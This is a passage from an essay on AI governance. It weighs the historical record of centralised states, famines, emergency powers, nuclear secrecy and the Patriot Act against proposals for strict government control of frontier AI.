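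Any limit on hardware also becomes harder to enforce over time. As researchers find more efficient methods, people can train the same model with fewer chips, so a fixed limit permits more dangerous systems each year. The enforcer must then keep lowering the limit until it covers ordinary computers, or stop research into more efficient methods. MIRI's draft would restrict the research, so governments would have to police what scientists study and publish as well as what they build.

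## What the record of centralised states shows

Any government able to enforce a strict limit on AI would hold a lot of central power. Some critics think such power is dangerous whoever holds it. Defenders reply that only unchecked power is dangerous, and that courts, elections and a free press can keep a strong central government safe. The worst governments of the twentieth century can't settle this, because they were both centralised and unchecked. Better evidence comes from studies that measure centralisation and checks on power separately, and from states that were centralised or unchecked, but not both.

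### Rummel's count

The American political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word democide for killing by governments away from the battlefield. It covers genocide, massacres, executions and deaths in labour camps, as well as deaths that a government causes through reckless indifference to life. Rummel estimated in *20th Century Democide*, the first chapter of a 1994 book, that governments killed almost 170 million people in these ways between 1900 and 1987, and he thought the true number could be near 360 million. About 38.5 million people died in battle over the same period.

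Fifteen regimes killed at least a million people each. Communist regimes and Nazi Germany were responsible for 84 per cent of those deaths. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for less than four years, killed more than 31 per cent of the population.

Rummel concluded that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." His explanation was that in freer societies, churches, unions, companies, government agencies and newspapers pull officials in different directions, so a group of leaders can rarely unite behind a plan for mass murder. If they did, someone who disagreed would probably leak it.

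By Rummel's count, democracies committed about 1 per cent of the killing, nearly all of it against foreigners in wartime. His examples include the bombing of German and Japanese cities and American massacres in the Philippines. He thinks these cases support his theory, because officials acted in secret and censored the press, which created pockets of unchecked power inside democratic states. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any atrocity by a democracy will involve some secrecy.

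In *Statistics of Democide* (1997), Rummel tested whether centralised power or total power predicts killing better. His measure of political power covers how centralised and dictatorial a government is, while total power covers how far the regime also controls businesses, religious institutions and private life. The two can differ widely. Saudi Arabia's monarchy may score higher than the Soviet Union on political power, because the Soviet Union had a legislature and a ruling committee, but Saudi Arabia controlled far less of society.

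In Rummel's data, total power had a correlation of 0.50 with the killing of a regime's own people, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation between regimes. Political power mattered much less. The killing also rose faster as regimes approached complete control. Rummel's figures are therefore better evidence against regimes that allow no independent institutions than against centralisation as such.

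The test has some weaknesses. Rummel included all 141 state regimes that he believed had committed democide, but only 73 of the other 291, which he picked by hand to cover a range of cultures and types of government. Those 141 make up two thirds of his sample but one third of all the regimes, so the sample can't show how likely a given centralised state is to kill. His measure of political power also mixes centralisation with dictatorship, and a study that separated the two would be a fairer test.

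### How far to trust the numbers

In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's claim that Josip Broz Tito's government in communist Yugoslavia was responsible for more than a million deaths. Dulić found that Rummel's estimates relied largely on hearsay and claims by highly biased authors. The total was much too high and conflicted with Rummel's own data on how many people were missing from Yugoslavia's population.

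Rummel collected published estimates, high and low, and settled on a figure in between, assuming that exaggerations and underestimates would tend to cancel out. Dulić objects that this fails when the estimates are far apart. Suppose a cautious source gives 100,000 deaths and an angry exile gives 1.9 million. The midpoint is a million, even if a careful demographer would say 200,000. Because estimates can't go below zero but have no upper limit, exaggerations can shift the midpoint further than underestimates can.

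Dulić studied only one country, and the criticism applies to the rest of Rummel's work only if the sources there are equally poor. Even then, his broad ranking would probably hold. Rummel attributes about 138 million deaths to totalitarian regimes and roughly 2 million to democracies. If he overstated the first number threefold and got the second one right, totalitarian regimes would still have killed more than twenty times as many people as democracies.

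Comparisons between individual dictatorships are much less reliable, partly because they depend on judgements about intent. Rummel originally blamed Mao Zedong for nearly 38 million deaths. *The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) recounts that in 2005 he raised his total for China to 73 million, mainly because he had decided to count the famine of 1959–61 as deliberate.

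### What comes before genocide

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff avoided most of the problems with death counts by asking only whether a mass murder happened. She began with 126 internal wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities or a rival armed movement then tried to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. Harff compared conditions a year before those killings with conditions in the 91 crises that didn't lead to mass murder.

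Six conditions distinguished the two groups. The odds ratios in the table show how many times higher the odds of mass murder were when each condition was present. For upheaval and trade, they compare countries near the top of the range with those near the bottom.

| Condition | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 |
| An earlier genocide or political mass murder since 1955 | 3.4 |
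| Little foreign trade | 2.6 |
| A ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
| An official ideology that excludes some groups | 2.6 |
| More upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.7 |

A country in crisis with none of these six conditions had about a 3 per cent chance of mass murder. Autocracy alone raised the chance to about 9 per cent, and all six together raised it to 90 per cent.

Harff defines an autocracy as a government in which a small elite chooses the leader and few institutions can restrain that leader afterwards. The category therefore reflects missing checks on power. A democracy that runs everything from its capital doesn't count as an autocracy, but a dictatorship that leaves local affairs to provincial governors does. Harff's study supports the view that unchecked power is dangerous, but it doesn't measure centralisation, so it can't show that centralisation is harmless.

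The model sorted 74 per cent of the cases correctly, which makes it useful but far from reliable as a warning. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett, 2011) found that it didn't produce a usable forecast without adjustment. The model missed the killings in Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972 because both countries were democracies the year before. In Chile, General Pinochet overthrew the elected government, and in the Philippines, President Marcos declared martial law. A government can lose its checks within months, and an official who received powers under the old rules may keep them under the new ones.

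Checks on government power can also fail while they are still in place. In July 1989 Sri Lanka's elected government was close to defeat by Marxist rebels, and it let the army act as it saw fit. Death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in about six months.

### How a modest shortfall became a great famine

Rummel and Harff mostly studied deliberate killing. China's Great Famine, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, is a harder case for defenders of central government, because much of the harm may have come from planners who wanted the victims to live.

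Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, report that food production per person fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, which is serious but shouldn't have killed tens of millions. After the government took its share of the harvest, the countryside still had an average of about 2,330 calories per person per day. By their generous estimate, 804 calories would have prevented mass death and 1,871 would have supported heavy labour and healthy children. Since the average was nearly three times what people needed to survive, some villages must have had far less than others.

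In China's famine, death rates were higher where farmers grew more food per person. In most famines, the regions that grow the least food suffer most.

Meng and colleagues explain both facts by the way the state collected grain. The state aimed to take whatever a region produced beyond what its people needed, so it took a larger share from fertile regions. It also fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old. Officials collected the quota even if the harvest was poor.

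A worked example from the study shows how this can starve people on the best farmland. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food to survive. There is a 20 per cent chance of a poor year, when harvests everywhere fall by a fifth. The planners want everyone to have the same amount of food on average, so they set fixed quotas based on the expected harvest.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
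|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the poor year, region A grows twice as much food as it needs and still goes hungry. The country as a whole has 336 tons and needs only 300. If the planners could see the harvest and adjust the quotas, each region would get 112 tons.

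To test this explanation, the researchers estimated how far each province's harvest fell short of what planners would have expected. Provinces with larger shortfalls had higher death rates, even after they allowed for how zealously local leaders had pursued the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Official harvest figures from those years are unreliable, so the researchers reconstructed harvests from weather, soil and other data that officials had less reason to falsify. They also checked the pattern by counting survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census. They conclude that rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

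Rigid quotas were sensible because local officials lied about harvests, understating them to keep grain and overstating them to win promotion. A quota that didn't depend on the latest report gave them less reason to lie. Verifying every harvest instead could take more than a year, and a committee of about seven people made nearly all the decisions.

Politics made the delays worse. A purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who might have projected the harvest. Mao cut the committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, voiced concern about a possible famine, but other leaders didn't believe that harvests had fallen, or put the blame on poor discipline at the collective farms. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died, and didn't send large amounts of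 grain to the countryside until 1961.

So central planners can cause mass death without wanting to. The peasants were the Communist Party's main supporters, and its leaders had good reason to keep them alive. But the failure was also political, because the same government had banned private grain stores and stopped hungry people from moving to places with more food. Many villagers could have survived the planners' mistake if they had been free to store grain or to move. The study compares provinces under a single dictatorship, so it can't show how many people would have died if a government with a free press had set the same quotas.

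A government can also use central grain collection to harm people deliberately. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, studied the Soviet famine that killed about seven million people. Ukraine grew enough food in 1932 to feed itself. Among provinces with similar harvests, the government took more grain from those with more ethnic Ukrainians, both inside and outside Ukraine. The researchers calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, Ukraine would have had 92 per cent fewer famine deaths.

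No document shows Stalin ordering a famine for Ukrainians, and official ideology treated all ethnic groups as equal. No records give deaths by ethnicity, so Markevich and colleagues had to infer the bias from differences between places. In 2015 Meng and colleagues, including Nancy Qian, had suggested that rigid quotas might help explain the Soviet famine too, but later evidence that Qian helped to gather points much more towards discrimination. Under either explanation, starving farmers needed to be able to keep some grain, leave or complain.

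### Why some plans fail

The anthropologist and political scientist James C. Scott looked for a pattern in such disasters in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Governments simplify what they govern so that they can measure and manage it. They give people fixed surnames, draw straight property lines and replace mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree. Scott calls this making society legible. It is often useful, but it leaves out local knowledge, such as which field floods in spring.

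Scott argues that simplification became catastrophic when planners were very confident that science could redesign society, the state was willing to force the design on people, and those people were too weak to resist. Soviet collective farming met all three conditions.

In the 1970s, President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania wanted rural people to have schools, clinics and clean water, and his government moved millions of them into planned villages. Officials often chose the sites for their access to roads. Many farmers ended up far from their fields or on poor soil, and food production fell. Far fewer people died than in China, but the plan failed for some of the same reasons.

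Two of Scott's conditions are about unchecked power, and the other two are about how planners think. An elected government can be just as overconfident, but its citizens have more ways to obstruct a bad plan before it ruins them. Scott also thought that large companies simplify the world in similar ways, so private control would not solve the problem.

Because Scott set out to explain failures, his book doesn't show how often central plans fail. Compulsory vaccination is also a standard scheme that officials impose with little regard for local opinion, and it has saved many lives.

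### The dangers of a weak centre

A state with too little power can also be deadly. All but one of the 37 mass murders on Harff's full list began during or just after a civil war, a coup or some other political upheaval. Governments didn't commit all of them. In Bosnia the killers were Serb nationalists, and in Angola both the government and the rebels took part. Rummel's tables also include China's warlords, who flourished because no central government could stop them.

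Harff also reports that full democracies rarely collapse, but partial democracies, especially poor ones, collapse more often than autocracies. Once a crisis has begun, however, a partial democracy is less likely than an autocracy to commit mass murder. Weakening a central government is therefore risky unless other institutions are ready to keep order.

Weak government causes deaths through neglect, and these get less attention than deaths in a famine. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared China with India, which has had no famine on the same scale since independence. Sen credits elections and a free press, which make it hard for a government to ignore starvation. But newspapers seldom report that a village still has no clinic, and China's government was much better at providing basic health care. Drèze and Sen calculated that by the mid-1980s, India's higher ordinary death rate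 caused nearly four million extra deaths a year. At that rate, India would lose as many people about every eight years as China lost in its famine.

The economic historian Werner Troesken found that American liberty had a similar downside. *The Pox of Liberty* (2015) follows smallpox, typhoid and yellow fever through the history of the United States. The Constitution left most health decisions to states and towns, and many of them let people refuse vaccination. Germany made smallpox vaccination compulsory nationwide in 1874, and the disease had almost vanished there by the early twentieth century. The United States was richer, yet it still had tens of thousands of smallpox cases a year in the 1920s.

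*The pox of politics* (Furton, 2022) separates two parts of Troesken's argument, that free individuals can infect other people and that constitutional limits make it harder for the government to stop them. Either would be a problem for AI safety if one careless developer could endanger everyone.

Troesken doesn't conclude that Americans should have given up their constitution. The same protections helped make the country prosperous, and sometimes they also helped public health. Cities could borrow more easily to build waterworks, which prevented typhoid, because lenders trusted the courts to enforce their contracts.

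The smallpox evidence has limits, too. By the 1920s most American cases were of a mild strain that killed few people, so the difference in deaths was much smaller than the difference in cases. Germany and the United States also differed in many ways besides their constitutions. Nor did public health require a dictator, since Germany's parliament debated and passed the vaccination law. The United States had no national rule, but its constitution allowed some compulsion. In 1905 the Supreme Court let the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, fine people five dollars for refusing vaccination during an outbreak.

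### Strong states that accepted limits

Centralisation and unchecked power are easier to distinguish in Europe's older history, because most countries acquired central government and limited government at different times. Dincecco (2009), in *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913*, dated the two changes in eleven countries. He counted a state as centralised once the national government could raise taxes at uniform rates throughout the country, and as limited once its parliament had regular control over the budget.

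Before these changes, many kings were both weak and unchecked. The kings of France and Spain had to bargain over taxes province by province, but could spend the money on almost any war they liked. Parliaments and provinces refused to pay more because they expected the king to waste the money. Kings then turned to forced loans and seizures, which confirmed the suspicion. In the eighteenth century, France and Spain raised less tax per person than England or the Dutch Republic, where representative bodies had more control.

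The Netherlands later centralised power with few limits on the ruler. French control brought a uniform tax system in 1806, and the constitution of 1815 gave King Willem I almost absolute power. Parliament could vote on the budget only once every ten years. Willem spent heavily on the army, public works and the monarchy, and hid the true state of the finances. Public debt rose to more than twice the country's yearly output, although Europe was at peace. When the state of the finances became known in 1839, parliament rejected the next ten-year budget and the king abdicated. From 1848 the government had to submit a budget every year.

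Across the eleven countries, states that were both centralised and limited raised significantly more revenue per person than states that were neither. Dincecco also tested for sudden changes in revenue without specifying the reform dates in advance, and many of the changes detected occurred close to the reforms. *State Capacity and Long-Run Economic Performance*, by Dincecco and Katz, found that fiscal centralisation was also associated with faster economic growth. Dincecco (2015) calls a state "effective" when it has both a uniform tax system and a parliament that monitors spending.

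The European record shows that a strong central government can be a limited one. Together with the other cases, it gives examples of every combination of strong or weak and limited or unlimited government. But higher taxes are not the same as safety, and several of these European countries ruled colonies brutally while their parliaments, in which people in the colonies had no votes, scrutinised budgets at home.

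| | Few checks on rulers | Effective checks on rulers |
|---|---|---|
| **Divided authority** | France and Spain before 1789: low revenue and costly wars | The United States in the early twentieth century: prosperity, but persistent smallpox |
| **Central authority** | The Netherlands under Willem I: hidden debts; China under Mao: famine | The Netherlands after 1848: higher revenue and open accounts |

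Willem and Mao are in the same category, but Willem left a large debt, while Mao presided over tens of millions of deaths. The difference fits Rummel's finding about total power. Willem controlled the treasury, while Mao's government also controlled food, work and movement, and people were afraid to tell it the truth. On this evidence, unchecked power is much more dangerous than centralisation, and it is worst when a government controls every part of life. Centralisation is also dangerous because it spreads one mistake across a whole country.

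### What carries over to AI

The worst cases are a poor guide to central control of a single technology, because an agency that licenses frontier models wouldn't control people's food or stop them from moving house. Nuclear energy is a closer match. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the sole owner of the material for atomic bombs, and the country remained a democracy. Secrecy still allowed serious abuses. In the 1940s, doctors working for the atomic programme injected hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent, and the public didn't learn the full story for decades. This is the sort of hidden pocket of power that Rummel described, and a classified AI project could contain one too.

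The comparison with nuclear energy holds only while AI remains one technology among many. If AI systems came to do most of the work, policing and communication in a country, whoever controlled them would have something much closer to total power.

An AI regulator might have only half a dozen developers to watch, which would be easier than getting accurate reports from thousands of places, as China's leaders had to. But the developers of a new model may not know what it can do, whereas farmers knew how much grain they had harvested. If a project's leaders had already promised to beat China by a fixed date, its engineers might also be as reluctant to report a bad test result as officials with grain quotas were to report a bad harvest. The anonymous dissent channel in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would help, provided that the leaders couldn't punish people for using it.

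Whether to divide authority over AI depends partly on how AI failures spread. If every province had set its own quota, one province's mistake would have starved only that province, and the others could have sent food. But a town that refused smallpox vaccination could infect its neighbours. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is more like a local crop failure, and having several developers and regulators limits the damage. A model that helps someone release a pathogen is more like smallpox, so there is good reason for a common minimum rule, though it could be as narrow as Cambridge's smallpox rule.

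The biggest difference between these cases and AI is the time available. China reduced its quotas only after the famine, and the Dutch got yearly budgets only after a king had nearly bankrupted them. Effective limits on the Dutch government came some forty years after centralisation. People who expect AI to transform the world within a decade can't rely on limits arriving that late, so they would have to write them into the same law that grants the power.

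European parliaments won those limits largely because kings needed money. A legislature that votes each year on an AI project's funding would have the same hold over it for as long as the project needed the money. Charles I of England sold monopolies and demanded forced loans to avoid asking Parliament for taxes. A state project could similarly do without the legislature's funding if it earned enough by selling access to its models.

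## How often emergency and security powers are abused or kept

European parliaments limited their governments' power slowly, by bargaining over money. Governments can gain new powers much faster in a crisis, when few legislators want to be seen refusing. Critics of safety advocacy expect governments to gain control over AI this way, then keep it after the danger has passed or use it for other purposes. These fears are separate, since a government can keep a power for decades without misusing it, or do great harm with one it holds for a few weeks.

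### The ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that crises explain much of the growth of the US government. *Crisis and Leviathan*, the Independent Institute's summary of his book of that name, describes how a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to that growth. Government expands during a war or depression and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, which Higgs calls a ratchet effect. Ideology helps to sustain the growth, because people who have lived under emergency controls come to see them as normal.

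The First World War is one of Higgs's main cases. Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion in the mid-1920s. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917. The government returned them to their owners in 1920, but under a law that gave federal regulators much more power over fares and mergers.

Governments have also used some wartime powers for new purposes. A 1917 law on trading with the enemy let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency. In March 1933, when the country was at peace, President Roosevelt cited it to close every bank. Within days, Congress approved this by extending the law to peacetime emergencies. A month later, Roosevelt used the law to make people hand over most of their gold.

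Bryan Caplan, another economist, believed Higgs's account for over a decade until he read Tyler Cowen's critique, which he quotes in a post for Econlib (2014). Cowen thinks most of the growth in government would have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet its government is one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and earlier wars had produced a much weaker ratchet effect.

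This is a strong objection if the thesis is about spending. But according to *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of the book, Higgs cares about a government's "coercive power", which he thinks rarely matches its size. Sweden could spend heavily on pensions without gaining any power to close a bank, while an agency that licensed frontier models would have coercive power but cost very little. This reply makes the thesis harder to test, because nobody has a good measure of coercive power.

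### What happens under a state of emergency

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that about nine in ten constitutions now have rules for states of emergency. By 2017, 81 per cent of those with such rules let the head of state declare the emergency. Only 36 per cent of constitutions set a time limit and required the legislature to approve any extension, up from 19 per cent in 1979.

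*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. In those cases, the government had no right to declare the emergency, broke the rules during it or kept it going too long. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules. Emergencies over political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those over natural disasters. Emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful in countries whose constitutions listed many grounds for declaring one.

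The one-in-seven figure is only a rough guide to the risk of abuse. It would leave out a president who jails critics under a law that permits it, but might include a cabinet that missed a deadline during a flood. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. Many of these well-governed countries probably acted in haste under laws that fitted the situation badly, rather than out of eagerness to seize power.

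*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the chance of serious decline in an ordinary year were 2 per cent, it would rise to 3.5 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without a serious decline. But 86 per cent of the democracies that did decline significantly during an emergency went on to collapse, according to the researchers' own account of their early results in Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

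The study can't establish that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has good reason to declare an emergency, and a country in turmoil is likely to have both an emergency and a failing democracy. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first version of the paper, put the increase at 59 per cent. It compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

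Natural disasters help to separate the two, because they happen regardless of who is in power. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over man-made domestic events, but not with natural disasters. So emergency powers alone probably don't ruin a healthy democracy, but they are more dangerous when a leader can describe opponents as the emergency. An AI disaster would be man-made, so officials would have people to blame for it. Peltz also found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

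The best causal evidence is about war. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) compares countries that entered 135 conflicts after 1948 with countries that stayed at peace from five years before each conflict began to ten years after. The countries that went to war had not been getting less democratic beforehand. Their score on a democracy index then fell by about 3 per cent at once, and after ten years it was 13 per cent below that of the peaceful countries. The score kept falling for eight years, although the median conflict lasted three.

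The decline appeared in civil wars but not in wars between states, and only in a country's first conflict, in ethnically divided societies and where the government won. Governments that became more autocratic were no more likely to win. Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that war gives leaders an opportunity to take power rather than a military need for it. Their method gives good evidence that conflict causes the decline, but it can't show how much a leader's legal powers contribute, because a civil war changes much else as well.

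### The pandemic as a test

In 2020 almost every government faced the same emergency, the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) tracked 144 countries from March to December for the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish centre that measures democracy. They found at least one violation in 130 of them, though they didn't count lockdowns or postponed elections as violations in themselves.

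| Practice | Countries |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media or harassment of journalists | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no end date | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | 6 |

The media figure needs some caution because it includes countries that censored the news before the pandemic. Researchers often couldn't tell new restrictions from old ones, so they judged the general state of press freedom instead. Still, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) also concluded in *This Time is Different?* that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to curtail media freedom. Some ruled by executive decree instead of declaring an emergency, so strict rules on emergencies may push governments towards other tools.

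Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's overall level of violations and its reported deaths from Covid-19. Reported deaths are unreliable where a government controls the news, but the result held when they used estimates of excess deaths, which were available for 63 countries. This suggests that silencing journalists or suspending parliaments did little for public health. The study left out lockdowns, so it doesn't show whether they worked.

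The result is similar for natural disasters. Among up to 122 countries hit by disasters between 1990 and 2011, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, after allowing for how many people each disaster affected. This held whether or not the government declared an emergency, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths. Countries with such constitutions may be worse governed in ways the data don't capture.

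Studies of terrorism disagree about whether the wording of laws and constitutions affects how governments respond to attacks. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that in mostly autocratic Muslim countries, governments were more likely to increase repression after attacks if the constitution gave them more discretion. But *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), by the same researchers, found that the attacks themselves drove governments' responses, rather than counterterrorism laws or constitutional constraints. If the later finding also holds for AI, careful drafting will restrain a frightened government less than supporters of such drafting hope.

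### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Averages are a poor guide to the worst case. On the night of 27 February 1933, fire gutted the chamber of the Reichstag, Germany's parliament. Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks, and an election was six days away. Police arrested a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, in the building. Most historians think he acted alone, but the government announced that a communist uprising had begun.

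The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed the Decree for the Protection of People and State. It relied on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president suspend seven basic rights when public order was in serious danger. The decree suspended all seven, including personal liberty, free speech and the privacy of letters and telephone calls, and gave detainees no right to go before a judge. It applied "until further notice" and let the national government take over any state government that failed to restore order.

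Police arrested thousands of communists, including members of parliament, and the party could no longer campaign openly. The Nazis still won only 44 per cent of the vote in the March 1933 election and needed a coalition partner for a majority. Within days they used the Reichstag Fire Decree to take over the states they did not yet control, including Bavaria. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The act needed a two-thirds majority. The communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, storm troopers filled the building, and only the Social Democrats voted against it.

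The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, but the regime renewed it because nobody was left who could refuse. The fire decree remained in force until 1945.

As a safeguard, Article 48 let parliament demand the end of any emergency measure. But Hindenburg had dissolved parliament on 1 February, and after the election the government had a majority. Rule by decree was also familiar by then. Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president and a committed democrat, used Article 48 more than 130 times, often against real revolts. In 1932 the president issued about sixty emergency decrees, while parliament passed five laws. Hitler inherited a power that democrats had made routine, an extreme case of the successor problem.

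The Reichstag Fire Decree helped end German democracy, but Hitler also had a private army and conservative allies who thought they could control him. The decree sped up his takeover and gave it a legal form, which made it easier for police and judges to go along. The fire was real, and an arrest at the scene made the official story believable long enough for the government to act on it.

### Nuclear secrecy and the Atomic Energy Commission

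The danger of atomic bombs was clear without exaggeration in 1946, and Congress tried to guard against abuse. It transferred control of the bombs from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a group of five civilians overseen by a special congressional committee.

Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, anything about the design of atomic weapons or the production of their explosive material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. The rule is still law, and can apply to people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 officials persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had no access to classified documents. They dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

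Secrecy gave officials a way to punish dissent. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, advised against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, which ended his influence on nuclear policy. The government annulled the decision in 2022, fifty-five years after his death.

Civilian control restrained the generals, but it also had the unplanned result of concentrating the power to use nuclear weapons in one official. After the destruction of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his approval, and later policy left the decision with the president. Once missiles could arrive within half an hour, presidents and their advisers organised the whole system around the president's order, and no law requires the president to get anyone's agreement first.

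The Commission's other weakness was a conflict of interest. A 1954 law allowed private nuclear power stations and required the Commission both to promote the new industry and to keep it safe. A 1957 study for the Commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When researchers updated the work in the mid-1960s, they found that the worst case could be 45,000 deaths. The Commission did not publish the new results until 1973, when it faced pressure under the freedom of information law. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator.

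Civilians kept control of the weapons, and the danger never went away, so the government had a genuine reason to keep most of its powers. But outsiders didn't learn of the Commission's failures until years later, partly because the Commission decided what they could know. A state AI project that built models and also judged their safety would have the same two roles as the Commission.

### Did the Patriot Act's expiry dates work?

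Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it easier for the government to search and monitor people. Some legislators feared they were acting in panic, so Congress set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

| Power | Original expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen provisions, such as sharing wiretap information with intelligence agencies | End of 2005 | Congress made them permanent in 2006 |
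| Court orders for business records | End of 2005 | Renewed several times, narrowed in 2015, lapsed in March 2020 |
| Wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone | End of 2005 | Renewed several times, lapsed in March 2020 |
| Monitoring foreign suspects with no link to a group (added in 2004) | End of 2005 | Renewed several times, lapsed in March 2020 |
| Searches that the target learns of only later | None | Remained in force |

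Judging by this record, an expiry date mostly delays when a power becomes permanent. Congress made fourteen of the act's original sixteen temporary provisions permanent at the first deadline. The powers that did lapse had lasted more than fifteen years, and the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun. They lapsed because the House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal and President Trump threatened a veto.

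The search power in the last row drifted furthest from its purpose. In the 2013 budget year, agencies made 11,129 requests for delayed-notice searches or extensions. Most concerned drugs, and only 51 concerned terrorism. Because the power had no expiry date, Congress never had to decide whether it wanted an anti-terrorism law to be used mainly for drug searches.

The deadline on the records power helped only after the public learned that the power was the basis for the bulk collection of phone records that Patel describes. Congress had renewed it in 2006, 2010 and 2011, before Snowden's leak revealed the collection and changed the politics. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised bulk collection.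 The power was due to expire less than four weeks later, so its defenders needed votes to keep it, and Congress renewed it only in a form that ended bulk collection.

The deadline therefore worked once legislators knew what they were renewing. Courts could also act without a deadline. The FBI used national security letters to demand records without a judge's approval. In 2004 a federal judge struck down the law behind them, and Congress rewrote it to let recipients object in court.

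A deadline limits emergency powers much less when the executive can extend it alone. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, calls this an "exit problem", because laws set out in detail how an emergency begins but not how it ends. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed one concerning Iran every year since 1979. By September 2025, presidents had declared 89 emergencies under the act, according to UCF Global Perspectives' *Understanding Emergency Declarations* (2025). Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 to keep his emergency on the Mexican border. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders have some of this weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce could renew them, subject to court review.

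### When governments gave the powers back

Governments often give up emergency powers. Between the spring and the end of 2020, pandemic violations fell in 55 of the 144 countries that Edgell and colleagues tracked and rose in only 14. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier. In many democracies, courts and parliaments forced governments to weaken or withdraw measures, sometimes including useful ones. Elections also resumed, and *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* finds that every democracy that postponed an election in the first eight months of 2020 agreed on a new date when it did so.

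In February 2022, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau invoked the Emergencies Act against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and some border crossings, and the government froze some of their bank accounts. Canada ended the emergency after nine days. The act required both houses of parliament to consider the declaration, limited it to thirty days unless they extended it, and required a public inquiry afterwards. These requirements forced the government to explain itself, so Canadians could argue about the decision in public. The inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that Trudeau had met the legal test, but a federal judge ruled in 2024 that he had not.

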